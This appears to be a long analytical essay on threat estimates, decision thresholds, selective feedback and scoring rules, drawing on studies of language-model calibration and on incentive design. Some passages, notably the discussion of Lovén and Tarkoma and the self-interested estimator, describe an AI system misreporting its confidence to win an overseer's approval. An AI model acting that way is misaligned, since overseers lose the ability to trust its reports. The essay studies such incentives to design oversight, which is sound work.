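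Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the training signals are +1 and −1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the information that errors are now nine times as bad. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and nearly all groups had two or fewer.

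He and colleagues drop the division, which leaves signals of ±1 for the lower target and ±5 for the higher one. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target t approaches 1, they also multiply all rewards by (1 − t)^b and raise b from 0 to 1 during training. This stops the highest targets from dominating, and it doesn't change the best moment to answer because it shrinks rewards and penalties equally.

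On average over eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer about 19% of questions when the target was 0.1 and 49% when it was 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responds to the target, but a user who asks for 90% accuracy gets only 81%. An agent with the same fault would trust strangers who are too dangerous given the stated penalties for mistakes. The averages don't show whether the fault comes from overconfidence or from a cut-off that moves too little.

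This training is close to RLCR. Suppose the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and a model answers a question whenever the target is below some level s. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, where t is the target. Averaged over all targets, the model earns s − s²/2 if its answer is right and loses s²/2 if it is wrong. That is exactly half the RLCR reward for stating a confidence of s, so the model does best when s is its true chance of being right. This is an example of Buja and colleagues' result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of losses at single cut-offs. The match is approximate for He and colleagues' training, because their targets stop at 0.9 and b reaches 1 only at the end.

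Training on many confidence targets therefore rewards an accurate implied estimate, just as RLCR rewards an accurate stated one. A model trained only on confidence targets could still output a false number when asked, and a model trained only with RLCR could output the right number but not act on it.

### Do choices follow from stated estimates?

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt sets a penalty of between 0 and 100 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models mostly kept answering however high the penalty was. They would have lost much less if the right cut-off had been applied to their stated confidence, which suggests that their estimates were useful and the threshold was at fault.

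Yamin and colleagues ask more generally whether a model's stated estimate could be the belief behind its choices when nobody knows how the model weighs errors. They derive two conditions. First, the stated estimate should reflect all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If that group turns out to have the disease more often, the model had information that its estimate left out. Second, the model should become more likely to choose an action suited to illness as its stated probability of illness rises.

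One study tested four models on four diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases each. All 16 model-task combinations failed the first condition. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. The second condition had only one clear violation.

Neither condition can detect consistently inflated estimates. A model that multiplied the odds by nine before stating them would preserve all the information in its estimate, and its choices would still move in the right direction. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could game the tests deliberately, but even an unsophisticated agent could pass with inflated estimates.

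Specifying the costs allows a stricter comparison. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models 200 written cases, such as a student who might drop out. They first asked for a probability without mentioning a decision. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with costs and asked for both a probability and an action. They used five pairs of costs, with the correct threshold for acting ranging from 9% to 91%.

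When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Changing only the stakes also shifted that probability by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. This shift resembles the distortion that error management theorists attribute to people. But the measure ignores the direction of the shift, so it does not establish that the models raised the probability of the event with the worse consequences, and the new stakes may simply have confused them.

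Reasoning before answering reduced contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. The researchers then trained all six models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the action that followed from it. After this training, the same three models, when reasoning, contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of problems worded in familiar ways, though unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs still caused trouble. The training used no information about what had happened to the students, so it taught the models to act on their estimates whether or not those estimates were inflated.

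In another version, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Models answering without reasoning correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Setting an action threshold requires both costs, so a model that acts when either is missing has assumed a value that its user does not know.

Stronger models are considerably more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) includes a task in which models give threat estimates in almost exactly the sense used here. In the party game Werewolf, one player secretly tries to eliminate the others. Each model read the record of a game as an innocent player would have seen it, stated the probability that a particular other player was the werewolf, and made 13 decisions that depended on the answer. For most of the decisions, the prompt gave a threshold of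 33%, 20%, 10% or 5%, expressed as a probability, as the costs of two errors, or as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, then used that number to predict the model's other answers. This worked well for the most capable models across Werewolf, kidney-disease screening and forecasts of experiments. For the best of them, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the thresholds it was given. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the same decision was framed as a bet.

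These results are compatible if consistency improves with capability, though differences between the tasks may also explain them. Right-or-wrong grading teaches models to answer quiz questions rather than decline, a habit that doesn't conflict with judging whether a player is a werewolf. Smolin and Wilder also found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a single case depended on which line of reasoning it produced first. An auditor who asks a model for its threat estimate in a new conversation may therefore get a sincere answer that differs from the estimate behind the original decision.

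### Estimating an opponent's intent

Judging a game from its written record is easier to study than playing one, because a player's choices also affect what the opponent does next. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's belief about its opponent through the reasoning it writes during repeated games. Some opponents always cooperate, some choose at random, and some play tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. In most games, the model was more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the opponent correctly. Against tit-for-tat, it ended almost half the rounds with the wrong belief about its opponent, but it learned to cooperate in the rounds where its belief was correct. It also struggled to identify random opponents, and tended to defect against them.

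That leaning could come from an inflated estimate of the opponent's hostility, from caution under an accurate estimate, or from greed. In many such games, defecting earns more than cooperating against an opponent who does not react, so a greedy player with no suspicions would show the same leaning.

In the security dilemma in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), attacks are hard to interpret as evidence of suspicion. Two models repeatedly choose whether to attack, and the game ends once either does. The best outcome for a model is attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. In a single round, attacking is better whatever the opponent does, so a model should attack at any threat estimate. In the repeated game, the estimate can affect the choice only through the value of further peaceful rounds. To infer suspicion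 from attacks, an experimenter needs payoffs that make peace the better choice against a peaceful opponent.

Counting references to the opponent in a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to measure its threat estimates. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used two language models to classify the reasons that other models gave for their moves. One classifier counted opponent modelling only when the player explicitly guessed the opponent's strategy. The other also counted any reasoning that depended on past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had, which a player can do without estimating the opponent's intent.

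### Refusing one request from a thousand senders

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives an example of a low action threshold. The document describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. Claude usually cannot check who is writing to it or why, so Askell and Carlsmith, the document's main authors, suggest that it imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choose the best response to all of them. They describe such decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". They write that some tasks might be so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use its help to do harm.

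The formula for the action threshold shows how much harm a misuse must do to justify refusing everyone. Suppose refusing an honest sender does 1 unit of harm. If one sender in 1,000 would misuse the help, refusing everyone is better when a single misuse does more than 999 units of harm. At one in a million, the figure is 999,999. The harm from misuse might plausibly exceed either figure for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not for help with a practical joke.

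Claude can refuse a sufficiently harmful request and still believe that the person asking is 99.9% likely to be honest. The document explicitly allows Claude to decline such a request "even if this particular person is being honest". Under the same document, Claude should carry out some other tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, because they could do little harm or because the others benefit greatly. For those tasks, the probability of ill intent at which Claude should refuse is above 50%.

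An agent that put its caution into its beliefs would have to hold inconsistent opinions here. Suppose one person sends a request of each kind, and neither request reveals anything about the sender's motives. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, the agent would have to think the person probably malicious while reading the dangerous request and probably harmless while reading the other. An agent with an accurate estimate keeps the same opinion of the person and applies a different threshold to each request. Real requests do carry some evidence about motives. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases than when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, partly because the wording makes a harmful purpose more likely.

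A false belief about the sender would also affect the rest of the conversation. Claude might accuse the sender or refuse later requests that are safe. The document contains a warning that assuming malicious intent insults people who ask for legitimate reasons, and a separate request that Claude hold calibrated beliefs.

The document sets out Anthropic's intentions but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Examples of refusals alone could not teach a model why it should refuse, because a suspicious model and a careful one would produce the same refusals. Askell and Carlsmith have a similar worry, that training Claude on even narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of what it is. For instance, they fear that a rule of always recommending professional help could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly,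 a model trained to refuse without being given the reason might come to regard its users as enemies.

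## Learning only from the agents one trusted

An assistant that refuses a dangerous request from every sender never finds out which senders were honest, and a guard who turns away suspicious visitors never finds out which were harmless. Both get *selective feedback*, which means they learn the truth only about the cases their own decisions let them observe. With a low action threshold, most suspicious cases go unobserved, so a threat estimate can go wrong and stay wrong even if nobody inflated it on purpose.

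### Two groups with the same hostility rate

Suppose an agent meets northerners and southerners, and 8% of each group are hostile. The agent starts with an estimate of 5% for northerners and 15% for southerners. It holds these estimates as firmly as if it had already met 20 people from each group and found one northerner and three southerners hostile. Its threshold is 0.1, and it learns whether a stranger was hostile only by trusting them. In the table, exactly 8 in every 100 strangers are hostile.

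| Encounters with each group | Northerners | Southerners | Southerners, if the agent saw every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15% | 15% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 15% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 15% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 7.9% | 15% | 8.3% |

The agent trusts northerners, and some of them betray it, so its estimate of how often they betray rises towards the true rate. It never trusts southerners, so its estimate for them never changes. It would lose less on average by trusting a southerner (0.72) than by guarding against one (0.92), but it never sees the outcomes that would show this.

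Bad luck can have the same effect on a belief that starts out accurate. Suppose the agent starts with the correct estimate of 8%, held as firmly as if it had already met two enemies in 25 encounters. If any of the first four strangers is hostile, the estimate rises above 10% and the agent stops trusting the group. The chance of this is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. Good luck does less lasting harm, because an agent that has become too trusting keeps meeting strangers and discovers its mistake.

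An agent with inflated threat estimates and a cut-off of 0.5 would avoid the same strangers and learn equally little, so neither way of building in caution prevents the problem. The type of precaution matters more. A guard who locks the door can still see who tries to force it, but one who attacks first gets misleading evidence, because a peaceful stranger who fights back looks like an enemy.

### The fox that stops digging

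A far-sighted agent would sometimes trust a suspicious stranger in order to learn. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) calculates how much this helps, using a model of a fox that finds burrows. The fox gains 1 if it digs up a rabbit and loses 1 if it digs up a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox initially considers the two environments equally likely, and it has a 5% chance of dying at each step.

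The rule with the highest lifetime payoff is for the fox to keep digging after one badger, but to give up for good once badgers outnumber rabbits by two, when it is 90% sure that the environment is bad. The next dig after one badger loses 0.25 on average, but the information may be worth more than that.

After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in a good environment wrongly believed that it was probably bad, while only 0.2% of those in a bad environment made the opposite mistake. In a good environment rabbits are three times as common as badgers, so the chance that badgers ever lead by two is (1/3)², or one in nine, which matches the 11.1%. A more optimistic rule would help some of these foxes, but Meacham and Bergstrom point out that it would lower the average payoff.

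The fox gains as much from a rabbit as it loses to a badger, so this pessimism does not come from unequal error costs. The pessimistic foxes also do not have a cognitive bias in McKay and Efferson's sense. Nearly every fox in a bad environment eventually gives up, as does one in nine in a good environment, so about nine in ten of the foxes that give up are right, which matches their 90% belief. The foxes that give up in good environments are unlucky, having reasoned correctly from too little evidence. A biologist who studied only good environments might still wrongly infer that evolution had made foxes overestimate threats.

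Denrell and March (2001) called the general mechanism the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to learners who choose an option less often, rather than avoiding it entirely, when they think it is inferior.

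### Cynicism about strangers

People underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in a game for money. According to *The Trust Gap*, PsyBlog's summary of the study, 120 participants watched 56 videos and had €7.50 to keep or hand over. Money handed over could grow to €30, which the other person could share equally or keep. Participants expected 52% of the people to share, but 80% did.

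Trusting someone returns €15 if they share, so it pays on average when the chance of sharing is above one half. Trusting wrongly loses €7.50 and refusing wrongly forgoes a gain of €7.50, so the cost ratio is 1 and participants had no financial reason for caution. They were pessimistic anyway, and just as pessimistic when Fetchenhauer and Dunning paid them for accurate estimates. This suggests that they believed their estimates and were not adding a safety margin. The orchard studies did not pay participants for accuracy.

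Some participants learned what a person had decided only if they had trusted that person, some learned it every time, and some never did. Those with full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. The other two groups stayed more cynical, and the participants who got no feedback must have been cynical from the start. The experiment shows that full feedback reduces cynicism, but it cannot show that selective feedback caused the cynicism.

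*If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, published by Psychologie Aktuell, quotes an article by Fetchenhauer and colleagues that discusses this explanation alongside error management theory. They treat selective feedback as the more immediate cause and "better safe than sorry" as a possible evolutionary reason. They write that the cynicism vanishes when people see every outcome, but 71% is still below 80%. The rise is evidence against a bias that experience cannot correct. The remaining gap could be a smaller fixed bias, or it could just be slow learning, since participants with full feedback were still growing more trusting as the study went on.

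People also trust others more often than their own beliefs warrant, which gives them some of the feedback they would otherwise miss. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two earlier studies in which participants put the chance that a partner would share at 45% and 59%, when the true figures were 79% and 90%. Participants said they would need a 62% and 75% chance of winning to stake the same money in a lottery. By their own numbers, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and his co-authors attribute this to a reluctance to insult the partner's integrity. Participants overestimated the threat but acted less cautiously than their estimates justified, so an observer would not have seen their suspicion in their behaviour.

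### Rules that prevent their own correction

A false belief can survive even when an agent gets plenty of feedback. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call this a learning trap and study one that arises from selective attention. In tasks of this kind, people decide whether to approach cartoon bees, and a bee is dangerous only if it has two particular features together, such as two legs and single wings. Someone stung by such a bee may notice only the legs and avoid every two-legged bee from then on.

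If the four combinations are equally common, that person avoids half of all bees, and half of the avoided ones are harmless. Every bee they approach is safe, so their rule seems perfect. People fell into the trap even when Rich and Gureckis tried interventions that should have helped. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* replicated the trap when people got feedback only on the items they approached. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* found that young children explored more than adults in a task with such a trap and learned the task's true structure better.

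### Selective labels

Programs that learn from past decisions have the same problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, named it after the missing outcomes, or labels. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a version doctors have long known, called verification bias, in which only patients who seemed ill enough for the definitive test get a firm diagnosis.

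An agent's threat estimates can look perfectly calibrated on the cases it observed while its other estimates are badly wrong. Suppose its estimates are accurate when they are below 0.1 but three times too high when they are above it. If it learned the intentions only of strangers it had rated below 0.1, an auditor who checks its records will find no error.

Selective labels can also make estimates too low. Suppose a program correctly gives 1,000 visitors a 20% chance of being hostile, and a human guard turns away 400 who seem nervous, including 160 of the 200 enemies. Of the 600 he admits, 40 are hostile, or 6.7%. If nobody recorded the nervousness, a program retrained on these records would estimate 6.7% for all such visitors. If it then replaced the guard, it would trust them all, with an average loss of 1.8 per visitor, compared with 0.8 for protection.

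Repeated retraining can make things worse, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, retold here with strangers. Everyone is peaceful, one in ten is a local, and the rest are outsiders. The program has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the program trust locals more and outsiders less by the same amount. Training on everybody sets this number to zero, because outsiders are the majority. Training only on the strangers the program trusted raises the number to its maximum, because all of them are peaceful locals. If the maximum is 3 in log-odds, the program gives peaceful outsiders a 95% chance of being hostile. The model is artificially rigid, since it cannot trust both groups, but the mistake would never show up in its records.

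Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each missing outcome's probability and training against the worst case within that range. In a simulated lending task, this did nearly as well as training on every outcome. But an engineer who knows nothing about the missing outcomes has to assume a range from 0 to 1. In threat detection, the worst case for a decision to trust is then that every avoided stranger was an enemy.

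The cost ratio also determines how much the missing outcomes matter. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that an evaluator can easily test a program that is stricter than the current decision-makers, but not one that is more lenient. Suppose the guards now turn away a group making up 5% of all strangers, and a new program would trust them. At a cost ratio of 9, the program loses 9 × 0.05, or 0.45, more per stranger than the guards do if the whole group is hostile, and 0.05 less if the whole group is peaceful. At a cost ratio of 99, the possible extra loss rises to 4.95. Records from guards of differing strictness can narrow the range, because a lenient guard admits some strangers whom a strict one would refuse.

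More records of trusted strangers will not settle how many of the others are hostile. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that even unlimited records can leave a program's largest average losses uncertain, and derives bounds on them by assuming a limit on how far the odds differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. Suppose 5% of trusted strangers of some kind were hostile, and the odds for untrusted strangers of that kind may be up to three times higher or lower. Their rate of hostility is then between 1.7% and 13.6%, so an agent with a threshold of 10% still cannot tell whether to trust them. The method also needs some observed cases of every kind, and an agent that applies its threshold strictly never observes the kinds it rates above that threshold.

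### Trusting a few suspects at random

The simplest remedy is to trust a small, random share of the strangers above the threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends this for an AI agent whose fast component decides which actions to carry out and so censors its own training data. Randomising only among the actions that already pass does not help, because the rejected ones are still never tried.

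With a cost ratio of z, trusting a stranger whose threat estimate is p loses (1 + z)p − 1 more on average than taking precautions.

| Threat estimate | Extra loss per test, cost ratio 9 | Extra loss per test, cost ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 4 | 49 |
| 90% | 8 | 89 |

In the earlier example, the agent needs just over 50 tests to bring its estimate for southerners below 10%. If 15% of southerners really are hostile, the agent loses a total of 25 over 50 tests. If the true rate is 8%, it saves 10 over those tests and then 0.2 on every southerner it meets afterward. An agent that tests one southerner in 50 has to meet about 2,500 southerners to complete 50 tests.

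An honest estimate is useful here too. An engineer who used the real costs but an inflated estimate of 61% would expect each test to lose 5.1 instead of 0.5, and might cancel the tests. But if a single miss could kill thousands of people, even an accurate calculation will usually rule them out.

### Cheap probes

A probe lets the agent test whether a stranger is hostile without risking the full loss. The agent might entrust the stranger with something of little value while keeping its other precautions. If a betrayal in the probe causes a loss of 0.9, probing a stranger with a 15% chance of being hostile adds 0.135 to the agent's average loss, about a quarter of what a full test would add.

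An enemy may behave well when probed and wait for a better opportunity. If 15% of a group are hostile and two thirds of those wait, probes will reveal a rate of only 5%. An agent that believes this figure will trust the whole group and lose 0.5 more per stranger than if it had never probed. When a miss does great harm, it is therefore safer to use probes to confirm suspicions than to drop them.

Sometimes someone else has already recorded the missing outcome, as when a hospital's former patients get their later care elsewhere. Mansouri shows that it is worth looking up the cases that remove the most uncertainty about large losses per unit of cost. In tests on loans whose repayment was known but hidden from the method, looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, while looking up the same share at random removed 16%.

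Where no record exists, some researchers use expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses to evaluate predictions about patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of how doctors had treated them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) fills in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. Using expert opinion exposes nobody to danger, but if guards all turn away southerners because of a shared prejudice, treating their agreement as evidence would add that prejudice to the training data.

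### Reweighting and the recorded threshold

Random tests add only a few suspicious strangers to the records, so an engineer has to give each one more weight. The usual weight is 1 divided by the probability of observing the case. Suppose the agent rates 2,000 strangers above its threshold and trusts a random 2% of them, or 40. Three of the 40 are hostile. Each counts 50 times, which gives an estimate of 150 enemies among the 2,000, or 7.5%. One more enemy among the 40 would raise the estimate to 10%, so a single stranger could change the decision.

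Reweighting adds no burden while the agent is operating, but it cannot replace the tests, because a stranger with no chance of being trusted would need an infinite weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that every kind of case had some chance of being observed and that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features. Byrd and Lipton also found that weights may lose their effect in deep networks as training goes on.

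Random tests and random probes work even if nobody knows the threshold, because a supervisor can randomly choose which of the agent's refusals to override. They would work even for a language model that outputs only an action. But concentrating tests just above the threshold, where they are least risky and most likely to change a decision, requires knowing the threshold. Reweighting requires knowing both the threshold and the testing rate that applied to each past case. If an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 and tests 2% of the strangers above it, a trusted stranger rated 7% should count once before the change and 50 times after it. Without a dated record of these settings, the engineer could still recover the right weight by rerunning the old program on the old cases, which isn't possible when the agent is a human guard.

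## Incentives and tests that keep the estimate honest

Random tests and reweighting can supply missing evidence, but they do not ensure that the threat estimate is reported truthfully. In this section, the *estimator*, a person or a program, reports the estimate, and a guard decides what to do about the stranger. The estimator, or the people who built it if it is a program, may gain from a false report.

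### What a scoring rule pays for

Suppose the estimator believes that a stranger has a 10% chance of being hostile. The guard will learn the truth and charge the estimator the squared difference between the report and the outcome. The average penalties for reporting 0.1 and 0.5 are

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.25.

For any belief p and report r, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The estimator cannot change the first term, which depends only on how unpredictable the stranger is. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. Exaggerating from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the average penalty.

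Small exaggerations are barely penalized, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the gap between the reported probability and the believed one. Reporting 11% instead of 9% adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty, but it changes the decision if the guard's threshold is 10%.

### An estimator with a stake in the decision

Suppose the guard takes precautions whenever the estimator reports at least a 10% chance that a stranger is hostile. The estimator's superiors blame it when a trusted stranger turns out to be hostile, but never for a false alarm. The blame is equivalent to a penalty of 0.4.

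An estimator that believes 5% and says so expects blame worth 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02. Reporting 10% avoids the blame and adds only 0.0025 to the scoring penalty, so it reports 10%. Inflating pays whenever

0.4p > (0.1 − p)²,

which holds for every belief from 1.7% up to the threshold. The guard ends up taking precautions against all these strangers and has a pile of reports that read exactly 10%. Making the scoring penalty ten times larger shrinks the range of inflated beliefs to between 5.4% and 10% but does not remove it.

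*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses this problem with the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a *compensation rule*, a payment that, when added to the expert's private benefit, gives a proper scoring rule. In the guard's case, this could mean refunding 0.4 to the estimator after every miss, which leaves only the squared penalty.

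The guard has to know the size of the stake to do this. If the guard refunds only 0.3, the estimator still inflates beliefs that fall between 3.8% and 10%. Boutilier proves that a decision maker who is unsure of the stake cannot guarantee honesty, but can limit how far the expert misreports and how much worse the decision becomes. The limits are tighter if the scoring rule penalizes errors more sharply near the decision maker's thresholds.

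An estimator's stake in the guard's decision does no harm if it matches the guard's own. Suppose the guard's threshold for taking precautions is a 10% chance of hostility, and superiors also blame the estimator for false alarms, one ninth as severely as for misses. The estimator then expects the least blame if the guard takes precautions exactly when the chance is above 10%, and an honest report brings that about. But this holds only while the guard's stakes stay the same. If a miss becomes 99 times as bad for the guard as a false alarm, the guard's threshold falls to 1%. An estimator still blamed in the old proportions expects less blame if the guard trusts a stranger with a 5% chance of being hostile, so it has an incentive to report a chance just under 1%.

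### Raising the bar

The guard could instead expect the inflation and allow for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an AI system that states how likely its plan is to succeed and receives permission to act if the figure is high enough. The system is rewarded for accuracy but also benefits from getting permission. They prove that the best approval rule for the overseer gives the system a reason to misreport, unless permission is worth so much that, by comparison, any system would lose little by lying.

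They also show that the overseer can still make perfect decisions by raising the bar for taking precautions until the estimator gains nothing by lying about a borderline case. For the blamed estimator, a borderline stranger has a 10% chance of being hostile, which means an expected blame of 0.04. The penalty for a lie of 20 percentage points is also 0.04, so the guard should set the bar at 30%. An estimator that believes the chance is 9% would then avoid 0.036 in blame by reporting 30% but incur a penalty of 0.044, so it tells the truth. One that believes the chance is 11% would avoid 0.044 in blame and incur a penalty of 0.036, so it reports 30% and the guard takes precautions. The guard can calculate this bar without knowing how common dangerous strangers are.

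A lottery can replace the sharp cut-off if it is steep enough. Here the guard could take precautions with a probability that rises evenly from zero at a report of 20% to certainty at 30%. With any gentler slope, some strangers are sorted wrongly, although Lovén and Tarkoma show that a slightly gentler slope does very little harm.

The reports are still false, because the estimator tells the guard 30% whenever its belief is between 10% and 30%. This is the biased design from the start of the report, in which an inflated number and a higher cut-off together produce correct decisions. The estimator privately holds an accurate belief, but nobody else can use the number it reports.

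### When the report decides what anyone sees

A mayor can always score the rain forecast for her ceremony, because she sees whether it rained wherever she holds it. A guard who learns a stranger's intentions only by trusting the stranger gets selective feedback, so the estimator's report determines whether there will be an outcome to score it against.

Suppose the guard penalizes the estimator by the squared difference between its report and the outcome, but only for strangers the guard trusts. An estimator that believes the risk is 5% and reports 5% gets an average penalty of 0.0475. If it reports 50%, the guard takes precautions, nobody learns the truth and there is no penalty, so it does best to call everyone dangerous. Now suppose the score is 1 minus the squared difference for trusted strangers and zero for the rest. An estimator that believes the risk is 20% scores zero if it reports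 20%, but about 0.83 on average if it reports just under the 10% threshold, so it does best to understate the danger. Adding 1 to the score for each scored case doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly when every case is scored, but when only trusted strangers are scored, it replaces an incentive to overstate danger with one to understate it.

Othman and Sandholm described this kind of failure in 2010, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. To reward accuracy, it pays each expert for improving on the previous prediction, which gave solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because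 the prediction for wind has not improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove that experts in a market have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Experts have no reason to be careful about an action that will never be chosen. There are rare exceptions with a single expert. The decision maker must also divide the score by the chosen action's probability. A guard who trusts a random 2% of the strangers rated above the threshold would multiply the penalty by 50 in those cases. Whatever the estimator reports, its average penalty is then the same as if the guard learned every stranger's intentions. Chen and colleagues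 compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

For a guard who only trusts or takes precautions, this is the same random testing that corrects selective feedback. Testing leads to much larger losses if the estimator must also predict the result of attacking a stranger, because the guard must then sometimes attack. Suppose attacking a peaceful stranger causes a loss of 100 and 5% of strangers are hostile. Attacking each stranger with a 1% probability causes an average loss of 0.95 per stranger, as much as taking precautions against everybody.

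Reducing the chance to one in 100,000 makes that loss negligible, but it also multiplies the score by 100,000, so an ordinary penalty of 0.25 becomes 25,000. A human expert could not pay that, and a program in training would almost never encounter the cases meant to keep its estimates honest. The estimator also has to believe that the guard would carry out the attack if the lottery selected it. A decent guard would refuse, so this method cannot elicit honest predictions about attacks on real people. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses scores scaled this way to train agents in simulation, where a random bad action harms nobody.

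### Asking for a recommendation instead

The guard can avoid the lottery by asking the estimator to recommend an action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, knowing that the decision maker will follow the recommendation. An ordinary proper scoring rule fails here because the expert scores best by recommending the action whose result is easiest to predict. In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has four possible outcomes, an honest prediction scores 0.25 on average for that action and 1 for the bad one. An estimator scored this way might recommend an action that is certain to lead to war over a peaceful one whose outcome is harder to predict.

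Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. An estimator that bears a tenth of the guard's losses does best when those losses are small, so it has an incentive to recommend the right action. If the guard offers more shares at rising prices, the number the estimator buys also reveals what result it expects. They prove that such schemes can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and its expected value, not about the probability of a particular outcome.

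Sometimes the expected value is enough to recover the threat estimate. If the only danger is a miss with a loss of 9, an expected loss of 0.45 from trusting means a 5% chance of hostility. But if trusting a thief leads to a loss of 9 and trusting a spy to a loss of 90, the same expected loss could mean a 5% chance of a thief or a 0.5% chance of a spy. Shares give the estimator no reason to say which, though a police officer and a counter-intelligence officer would both need to know. Shares therefore suit a guard who has one decision to make and will not pass the number on.

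Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making estimators compete by scoring two or more of them against one another, so that their scores add up to zero. An estimator then gains nothing by steering the guard towards an easily predictable action, because its rival's prediction improves as well. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that, under this scoring, the guard can always take the preferred action, without a lottery, by considering only the most favourable prediction it receives for each action. This removes the bad incentive that the scoring itself creates, but outside incentives remain, since two estimators that both expect blame for misses can both gain when the guard is too cautious.

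### Forecasts that change what they predict

A threat estimate can also affect whether an attack happens. If a government announces that a neighbour is probably preparing for war and arms in response, the neighbour may arm too. The theory of scoring rules long excluded this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a founding paper from 1956, in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that nobody involved can influence the event being forecast.

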